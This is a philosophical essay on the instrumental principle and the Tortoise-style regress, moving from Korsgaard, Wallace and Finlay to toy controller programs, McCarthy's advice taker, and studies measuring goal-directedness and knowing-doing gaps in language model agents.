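Korsgaard does want to explain this, so for her a tendency is not enough. As Tanyi reports, she points out that someone could be conditioned to always take the means to her ends, and then her beliefs and desires would merely cause her to act. Korsgaard thinks a rational agent acts because she herself recognises how the means are connected with the end.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard explains this connection through her account of willing, which Wallace describes as having two parts. First, someone who chooses to do something accepts a "law", a general principle about what gives her a reason to do it. When a tired tourist decides to stop at a café to rest her feet, she treats her aching feet as a reason to stop, and she would have to treat them as a reason on similar occasions. Second, in choosing, she commits herself to the principles that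 govern any choice, including the principle that she should take the means to her ends. Actively committing herself to resting in a café involves trying to do so, and she can't do this without going to one.

The law also helps Korsgaard explain how people can fail. A person who wills an end makes a law for herself that covers other occasions, including those when she is tempted to give up. In the roller coaster case, Korsgaard distinguishes the woman's will, which has settled on riding, from the impulses that can resist it. When the woman walks away, she breaks a law she made for herself, so walking away is a failure and not just an effect of her fear.

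Korsgaard repeats in her 2024 paper that it is misleading to call particular instrumental requirements analytic, because this suggests that nobody could violate them. She prefers to say that the general principle is constitutive of volition, and that attempts at volition do not always meet the standards that make them what they are. A tennis serve that goes into the net is still a serve, though a bad one, and the standard by which it is bad is part of serving. If willing is like this, a person can violate the instrumental principle, which meets Finlay's first condition.

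The account also has to explain how long these laws last. Finlay imagines that as a child he resolved never to make his future children eat vegetables, and never consciously gave up the resolution. He is surely not irrational when he now tells his daughter to eat hers. Korsgaard allows people to change their minds, as long as they do not do so all the time, but then we need to know why the woman who walks away from the roller coaster has not changed hers. Korsgaard's answer relies on the distinction between the will and the impulses that resist it. Finlay objects that people who act on a desire act voluntarily, so he does not think their desires can oppose their will from outside.

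### Ends that the agent sees no reason to pursue

Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that people can choose independently of their desires, and that choosing an end involves a commitment to it. But he denies that a person who makes this commitment must think she has any reason to pursue the end. Someone in a spiteful mood might resolve to burn all his room-mate's books without thinking that this is the best thing to do, or even that it is good in any way. He can still fail to carry out his resolution, for example by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen. His plan is enough to make this a failure, and he does not also need a law that justifies the plan.

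Korsgaard replies with a figure she calls the heroic existentialist, who sees nothing good about his end apart from his having chosen it, but regards his choice as giving him a reason. She thinks that to stay committed to an end despite distractions and weakness, a person must have something to tell himself about why he is doing so. Wallace answers that the man with the books can tell himself that he has resolved to burn them, without having to think that this justifies burning them.

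Wallace concedes that intentions to do what one thinks one shouldn't do not work well over long periods. If he thinks that he ought to spend next Saturday on admissions files, it would be odd for him to say that he intends to stay at home and watch the game. He would be hoping not to carry out his intention, and he could hardly plan around it. But such intentions can work over short periods. A man might decide to buy a bottle of rum while thinking that he really shouldn't, find the first shop closed and the second out of stock, and drive on to a third.

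Wallace argues that believing something commits a person to its truth, but that people can choose to do something without being committed to its being worth doing. The evidence is that "It is true, but I don't believe it" is paradoxical, while "I really ought to do this, but I'm going to do that instead" is not, and most people have probably said something like it. Korsgaard could say that the man buying rum accepts some weaker law, perhaps that rum is good in one respect. But he may not believe even that, and if he does, he also believes it would be better not to buy any. His choice must therefore involve something besides these judgments.

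The rum buyer also shows that the instrumental requirement does not depend on endorsing the end. If he is determined to have rum tonight and knows that only one shop is still open, he is at fault unless he intends to go there or gives up on having rum. So Wallace's objection does not rule out the weaker claim that intending an end commits a person to taking the means or dropping the end, whether or not she endorses it.

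It is less clear what this commitment consists in. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* counts Wallace among the philosophers who trace the requirement to theoretical reason, that is, to requirements on belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such explanations, which start from the idea that intention involves belief. In Nora's case, the explanation might be that if she intends to renew her passport, she believes she will renew it. She also believes she will renew it only if she now intends to hand in the form. If she knows she does not intend to hand it in, her beliefs are inconsistent.

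This would make means-end coherence follow from what an intention is, without a law or an endorsement. But it works only if intending something involves believing that one will do it, which is controversial, and only if Nora knows what she intends. If she wrongly thinks she intends to hand in the form, her beliefs are consistent, but she is still means-end incoherent.

### Why care about being an agent

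Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody can be an agent without being committed to taking the means to their ends. David Enoch has asked why anyone should care about being an agent rather than something very similar. Nora, for example, might not mind being something that forms plans and usually carries them out, but has no commitment to carrying them out. If she were like that and let a deadline pass, she would not have failed by any standard that applied to her.

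Finlay asks a similar question about Korsgaard's claim that, without such principles, a person would not exist as an agent. He notes that many philosophical and religious traditions, including Buddhism, teach people to give up the idea of a self, and he asks why someone could not reasonably choose this kind of non-existence. If the answer is that the person wants to be an agent, the authority of the instrumental principle depends on a desire after all. If the answer is that reason requires the person to be an agent, that requirement is less obvious than the principle it is supposed to support.

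One reply is that she has no real choice. Korsgaard imagines that a device in your brain will determine everything you think today. You decide to spend the morning working, and then you realize that the device made you decide this. You rebel and decide to go shopping, but the device must have made you decide that too. Knowing about the device does not help you decide anything. To do anything, you have to ignore it and make up your mind as if you were free. Korsgaard uses the example to argue that people must regard themselves as active, because there is no such thing as acting while regarding oneself as passive. If this is right, someone who asks whether to be an agent, and means to act on the answer, is already acting as one.

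This is a good reply to someone who proposes to stop making decisions. But it has the same weakness as Railton's answer to the sceptic, since it may show only that Nora cannot avoid being an agent, not that she has reason to be a good one. It also does not rule out Enoch's alternative, because a being with no commitment to its plans is not passive and would also have to ignore the device and make up its mind. To answer Enoch fully, Korsgaard would need to show that anything that makes decisions is committed to taking the means to what it decides on. Even then, Enoch could ask why one should make decisions in this sense instead of doing something very like it.

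### Accounts that start from action

Korsgaard, Finlay and Wallace begin with a state of willing or intending and ask how it is connected with taking the means. Tenenbaum begins with intentional action. On his theory, as Brunero explains it, the instrumental requirements apply to writing a book, not to the intention to write it. An agent reasons from pursuing an end to pursuing means that would suffice for it, and she is irrational if she knowingly fails to pursue some sufficient means.

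This connects ends and means more closely. Someone can take breaks while baking a cake, but they are not baking one if they never do anything towards it. In this sense Ann has no ends. She could still want to be warm, and perhaps even intend to be, but she is not pursuing warmth. A constitutive claim about *pursuing* an end is therefore much easier to defend than one about wanting or intending it. It is also less informative, because it doesn't answer the difficult question of how someone gets from wanting or intending something to pursuing it.

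Brunero objects that people can be irrational before they have begun to pursue anything. The swimmer who does not intend to register for tomorrow's race may not yet have packed his things or looked up the way to the pool. Tenenbaum suggests that forming an intention can itself be the first stage of an action, followed by a gap. Brunero replies that a gap needs something on both sides, so if the swimmer never does anything about the race, there is no action for the gap to belong to. Brunero also considers extending the theory so that intentions about the future count as starting points too. The objection does not affect Nora, who began pursuing her trip when she bought the ticket.

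*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* denies that means-end reasoning is what holds rational intentions and actions together. In one of its examples, someone intends to respect a friend's privacy and so decides to knock before entering her room. On this occasion, knocking is what respecting her privacy consists in, rather than a step that causes it. If this is right, a person could have intentions and carry them out without taking means in the ordinary sense. Hubin and others prefer a broader use of "means", on which knocking is a means too. The constitutive claim is therefore more plausible if it covers everything that carrying out an intention involves, not only the steps that cause a result.

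In *The Instrumental Rule* (2020), Jeremy Fix argues that the rule is to take means that actually suffice for one's end. Nearly everyone else assumes that it is to intend means that one believes to be necessary. Fix thinks his version explains everything the usual one can, as well as certain standards of correctness for exercises of the will that the usual one does not explain.

Suppose Nora does go to the passport office, but misreads a sign and hands in her form at the wrong counter, so nobody renews her passport. Her intentions and beliefs are coherent, but the means she took were not sufficient. It would be harsh to call her irrational. Finlay accepts that, in one sense, people ought to do what would actually achieve their ends, whatever they believe, but he does not think reason commands it. But Fix's rule may not need to be a command. A pianist who plays faithfully from a misprinted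 score plays wrong notes, though nobody would blame her for them. If the will is a capacity to bring things about, an exercise of it can go wrong in a similar way. We would still need to explain why it seems worse for Nora to stay at home, when she believes she must go to the office, than to go there and choose the wrong counter.

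## Computer systems: stored goals and the process that acts on them

We cannot easily settle whether someone like Ann could exist, because we cannot look inside her and separate what she wants from what is missing. A computer program is easier to examine because we can read both its stored data and the instructions that operate on the data. When we add something, we can tell which of the two we have added to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, used Carroll's dialogue to draw this distinction in his 2008 essay *Created Already In Motion*.

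### Fuzzle

Yudkowsky pictures a mind as having a "belief pool" that contains everything it believes. On this picture, the Tortoise lacks a process that adds Y to the pool when the pool contains X and "if X then Y". Carving if-then statements on a rock doesn't give the rock such a process either.

He calls a process like this a dynamic. Some readers misunderstood the word, so he added that a dynamic is something that happens inside a system over time, not data the system stores. A dynamic can't be written on a piece of paper, because paper doesn't do anything.

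He then turns to action and invents the word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind reasons by modus ponens and has two beliefs:

- **A.** If a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling the toddler off is fuzzle.
- **B.** There is a toddler on the train tracks.

The mind concludes that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it acts on this only if it also has a dynamic that sends an action to its "action system" whenever the pool contains the belief that the action is fuzzle. Giving it the belief that sending fuzzle actions to the action system is itself fuzzle would only add one more belief about what is fuzzle. Proving to it that minds with the dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it would help only if it already had another dynamic, one that replaces its own code with code it believes to be more fuzzle.

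One commenter took "fuzzle" to mean "morally right". Another replied that a system sends all its decisions to its action system, so the word is closer to "chosen". The second reading fits the essay better. On either reading, the belief that something is fuzzle is more like Ann's belief that she ought to close the window than her desire to be warm. The example therefore concerns the step from a verdict to an action. A mind would also need something that matches means to ends.

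A commenter called Ari objected that the Tortoise would not be satisfied, because the mind might also need Dynamic 2 to run the first dynamic when the pool contains "X is fuzzle", Dynamic 3 to run Dynamic 2, and so on. Yudkowsky replied that "dynamics don't say things; they do things".

The reply is correct. Ari's Dynamic 2 starts from "a dynamic saying" that fuzzle actions go to the action system, which treats the first dynamic as a sentence that something else has to read. If the first dynamic operates whenever the pool contains "X is fuzzle", it has already sent X to the action system, so Dynamic 2 is unnecessary. Some processes do need another process to start them, as a program needs an operating system, but this series is short and ends with circuits that work without further instructions. Ari may only have been presenting the Tortoise's argument, since he concludes in the same comment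 that rules of inference are the machines into which we feed the axioms.

### A program with and without its loop

Suppose an engineer fits Ann's window with a motor and a small computer. The computer stores two lists and runs a loop:

```
GOALS
  the room is warm

BELIEFS
  closing the window      ->  the room is warm
  switching on the lamp   ->  the room is bright

LOOP (once a minute)
  take each goal that is not yet met
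  find a belief with that goal on the right
  do what stands on the left
```

When the room is cold, the loop takes the only goal, finds the first belief and closes the window. It leaves the lamp off because no goal matches the belief about the lamp. If the engineer adds "the room is bright" to the goals, the loop will switch on the lamp after dark, even though she has written no instruction about when to use it. If the glass breaks and she deletes the belief about the window, the loop will no longer close the window. The loop is a crude means-end disposition because it works for different goals and responds to changes in the beliefs.

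Now the engineer deletes the loop and keeps the lists. The next morning is just as cold, but the window stays open. She adds a goal, "you take the means to your goals", and a belief, "closing the window -> you take the means to your goals". Closing the window would now serve two goals, but the window stays open. She can add a third goal of acting on the second, with a matching belief, and keep adding entries until the memory is full, as Achilles does with premises in his notebook. Without the loop, the system still won't close the window.

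If she puts the loop back, the window closes within a minute. The added goal leads the loop to close it, but the loop would have done so with only the original goal and belief.

We had to stipulate that Ann's failure was complete and that she had no other route to the window. The engineer can check the corresponding facts about the controller by reading the program and inspecting the wiring, but she can't learn anything about people from what she finds.

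The example shows that entries on these lists cannot do what the loop does, whatever we call them. Someone may object that without the loop the controller has no goals, so it cannot fail to act on them. GOALS is indeed only the engineer's label, and she could have called the list FEARS without changing what happens. But the example does not depend on the controller having goals in any richer sense.

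The engineer could also build a controller that resembles Nora. Suppose the loop runs only when the battery is more than half full. The engineer adds the goal "the battery is full" and the belief that switching on a charger will fill it. The loop now switches on the charger whenever it is running and the battery is not full, so the battery is too low on fewer mornings. The added goal helps because the loop sometimes acts on it.

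### Rules that a system gets from text

The engineer supplied the missing loop by writing it into memory. A computer stores its programs as numbers, just as it stores its data. The loop worked because the processor fetched those numbers one after another and carried out the operations they stand for. If she had copied the same numbers into the list of beliefs, the processor would not have carried them out.

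Suppose a second controller has the two lists but no means-end loop. It also has a third list, RULES, and an interpreter, a routine that reads each rule and carries it out. At first the only rule is "At noon, ring the bell". The bell rings every day at noon, though no listed goal involves it, and the window stays open in the cold. The engineer then adds a rule: "When a goal is not met and some belief links an action to it, do that action." The interpreter carries out this rule and the window closes, so the added sentence has given the system a means-end disposition.

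This is compatible with the practical regress, which concerns additions that a system has to pursue as ends. The new rule is not on the list of goals, and the interpreter does not look for a means of following it. But if the engineer deletes the interpreter and adds the rule "Carry out the rules on this list", nothing happens. She could write a second interpreter as text and have the first one run it, as programmers often do, but the first one would still have to be running. The regress therefore applies to whatever carries out the rules, though most particular rules can come from text.

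Ari made a related point about Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. A machine that is not universal cannot simulate one that is, since it would then be universal itself. Ari concluded that some computers can program themselves and others cannot, and that "no amount of programming can change the latter into the former".

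The second controller does not need to be universal. An interpreter that can run only rules of the form "when this happens, do that" would be enough for the engineer's new rule. But Ari's contrast still holds between the two controllers, because no number of added goals and beliefs will give the first one a rule.

She could open the case and install an interpreter, as a surgeon might repair Ann's brain. Another commenter on the essay observed that there is no sharp physical line between telling a system something and setting it in motion. Even a rock can acquire new dynamics, but only after someone builds a machine out of it.

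A person could in principle be like the second controller. Suppose Ann never takes the means to her ends but has always done what she is told. When a friend says "Close the window", she closes it. If she could also obey general instructions, the friend could give her the means-end disposition by saying, "Whenever you want something and see how to get it, do it", provided she obeyed without having to treat obedience as an end. Neither controller shows whether real people can take on a policy this directly.

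### McCarthy's advice taker

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program, the advice taker, that would keep most of its practical reasoning in a list of sentences. Users would improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it" about its surroundings and what they wanted from it, without needing to know how it worked inside. Earlier theorem-proving programs had their search methods built in, but McCarthy wanted to express even these methods as sentences, as far as possible.

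McCarthy's design could not consist entirely of sentences, however. The basic program would deduce immediate conclusions from the list of premises, and when a conclusion was an imperative, the program would take the corresponding action, such as printing a sentence or moving one to another list. So the design needs one routine to draw conclusions, which the Tortoise lacks, and another to act on them, which Schueler's narrator lacks when he sprints past Mrs. Ganderhoot. A means-end rule could be one of the premises, just as one is on the second controller's list of rules. It would then contribute to what the program deduced, but the program would still need routines to draw conclusions and act on them.

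In McCarthy's main example, someone is at his desk at home and has to get to the airport, and the program is supposed to conclude that he should walk to his car. In the discussion after the talk, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this could not follow from the premises by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper and the traveller could also cancel his flight. These objections apply to practical reasoning generally. Because the traveller could take a taxi, walking to the car is not a necessary means. If he cancelled the flight, he would be dropping the end, which the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence allows.

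McCarthy answered that he had not been proposing a practical problem for the program to solve. He said the intended conclusion was the instruction to walk to the car, not the statement that the traveller is at the airport, because the model did not allow "one to deduce one's way to the airport". The traveller would still remain at his desk until something carried out the instruction.

Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine that stored millions of facts would pick out the ones relevant to its problem. McCarthy had left this question for another paper. The program also has to select facts, and a stored list of which facts are relevant would help only if the program consulted it at the right time.

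### Language models that do less than they can

A large language model is a program that produces text through calculations that depend on billions of numbers, which are set by training on large amounts of text. People turn it into an agent by giving it a goal in a prompt and carrying out the actions it writes. The goal is then a stored sentence, like the entry on the controller's list. The engineer can read the loop that acts on her controller's list, but no separate loop is visible in a language model, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour how well it acts on the goal.

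A model may miss a goal only because the task is too hard for it. To separate this from a failure to use its abilities, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared a model's result with what it could have achieved. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with its abilities − random result).

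Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and full use of its abilities would give 18. The model gains 2 of the 3 centimetres it could gain over chance, so its goal-directedness is about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

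The blocks were imaginary and between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the height. To estimate the best result, the researchers first recorded each model's errors when its only task was to find the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required a model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build the towers despite random interference, or to do all of this together.

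Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured the blocks less often when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, did not take them, and built a poor tower. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to a full score even on tasks that involved measuring.

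When the researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash in the instructions to "really go for it", its towers improved but stayed well short of what its abilities allowed. Its towers got worse when the instructions said that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother".

The encouragement is fairly close to Ann's D1, the desire to take the means to her ends, and it helped somewhat. But Gemini was already measuring and stacking blocks before anyone encouraged it, so it was in Nora's position. We also don't know whether the encouragement worked as an extra goal. It may have changed the model's output more directly, as a new rule changes what the second controller does.

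### Models that write down the better action and take another

A different experiment comes closer to separating a correct judgment from the action. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave language models bandit problems. A model sees several buttons, each paying out at random around its own unknown average, and tries to collect as much as it can in 50 presses. It should sometimes try buttons other than the best so far, since one it has hardly tried might be better. A standard method scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely, and always presses the button with the highest score.

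The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 such problems. The model worked out the right button in 87% of cases. Yet even when its calculation was correct, it chose that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best button among those it had already tried, which the researchers call the greedy choice. (Their introduction gives 64% for greedy choices.) They call this failure to act on a correct calculation the knowing-doing gap.

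The gap seems to depend heavily on what the better action is. When the researchers made the same model try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. So it can choose sensibly among buttons it has tried, and its main failure is that it doesn't explore enough. The researchers also trained two smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding their results on such problems. Both models then lost less by their choices, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons increased this further. The training changed the process itself, much as practice might change a person, rather than just adding a goal to the prompt.

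*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and a different small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of cases, and chose the right button in 41.6% of those. Further training, meant to make it better at reading research papers, raised these figures to 16.5% and 50.3%. Choosing at random would be right a third of the time, so the original model's correct reasoning seems to have had little influence on which button it chose.

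Results from October 2026 suggest that more recent models have similar trouble. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 decisions by the model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it represented itself as being, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. Compared with the best action given its estimated belief, the model's actions lost an average of 0.467 in value when it had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

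The improvement did not come from a clearer representation of the maze. The researchers could read the model's location to within one square 95.5% of the time before it reasoned, but only 60.8% of the time afterwards. The figures for lost value are rough because they depend on inferred values that correctly predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

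Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported, in answer to separate questions, that the way was blocked. The model may therefore resemble Marcus's absent-minded professor, who did not have what she knew in mind when she acted.

Such failures may have no single cause. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the knowing-doing gap was the largest source of error for every strong system it tested, including one that reasons before it answers. Depending on the system and the situation, the cause was a failure to combine facts, distraction by irrelevant cues, or a poor choice of the next sub-goal. One system read its situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, an improvement that no amount of additional facts produced. Adding an end helped because the system could already act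 on ends of that size.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reported that an agent handled instrumental goals well but that irrelevant objects resembling goals distracted it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that write a correct algorithm for a problem and then fail to follow it. It describes a remedy in which an external interpreter executes the algorithm. The combined system then does what the algorithm specifies, although the model alone still would not.

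### Outcomes that a model prefers

The bandit and maze tasks give a model its goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked instead whether models work harder for outcomes they themselves prefer. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, make many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. Each model chose consistently enough that a ranking based on some of its choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy on average.

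The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won, and that outcome was either high or low in the model's own ranking. Language-model judges compared the results without seeing the prompts. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, about what chance would give, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

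The models could have done better, since their work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort, with a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences altogether.

These models look more like Ann than the others do. They have a preference, and the prompt includes a way to satisfy it, but they do not act accordingly. There are other explanations. A model might not treat the sponsor as real, or it might already be working as hard for the low-ranked outcome as for the high-ranked one, because it writes for the user in either case. Choosing one outcome over another when asked also need not involve having either as an end. For example, someone who says she would rather save an owl than a heron may not have saving owls as a goal.

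### Why these experiments do not test the regress

All these models fail only partially. A model that never wrote anything as a means to an end would not measure a block, calculate a score or answer in the required form. Even Gemma2 27B sometimes pressed the button that its correct calculation favoured. If an instruction to try harder improves such a model's work, that does not refute the regress any more than Nora's reminder does. An added incentive that makes no difference does not confirm the regress either, because other instructions do affect the same model.

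To test the regress, we would have to add a goal to a system that never acts on any goal and see whether it acted. The first controller without its loop is such a system, but we already know it would not act. If the window did close, the engineer would look for a loose wire or another program rather than conclude that the new goal had supplied the loop. The regress follows from its assumptions, so an experiment can only show whether a given system meets them.

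The experiments bear more directly on whether one mechanism produces all of a system's means-taking or each kind of task has its own. Everitt and colleagues' eight models ranked in roughly the same order on each of the four main tasks, and in a similar order on how high a tower they would rebuild after it fell. This suggests a common factor across the tasks, though all of them involved stacking or measuring blocks. The varied causes in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* suggest instead that different tasks have different mechanisms.

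The figures are also a poor guide to the size of the gap in the strongest systems of late 2026, because Everitt and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and most of the later studies used small or inexpensive ones.

### What it takes to attribute a goal

When someone says that a chess program is trying to win, she usually means to explain or predict its moves. This helps her predict that it will take an undefended queen, because taking the queen is a means to winning. It wouldn't help her predict the moves of a program that stored the sentence "White wins" but had no tendency to choose moves that lead there. A system has a goal in this sense only if it has at least some tendency to take the means. Gemma2 27B's failures are therefore compatible with its having the goal of collecting a high payout, since it also makes many choices that serve that goal. The controller without its loop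 has a goal only in the engineer's sense that there is an item on a list called "goals".

The tendency does not imply any particular goal. If the engineer replaces the stored goal "the room is warm" with "the room is cold" and adds the information that opening the window cools the room, the same loop will open the window in winter. One commenter remarked about Yudkowsky's essay that having to start somewhere does not mean starting in the right place.

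A model's behaviour can also fit more than one goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once and builds a slightly low tower scores poorly if its goal is the tallest tower, but it might score very well if its goal is to hand in a passable tower quickly. More runs with the same instructions might not show which goal it has. It would help to see what the model does when measuring takes no time, or when it is offered a slow way to build a perfect tower.
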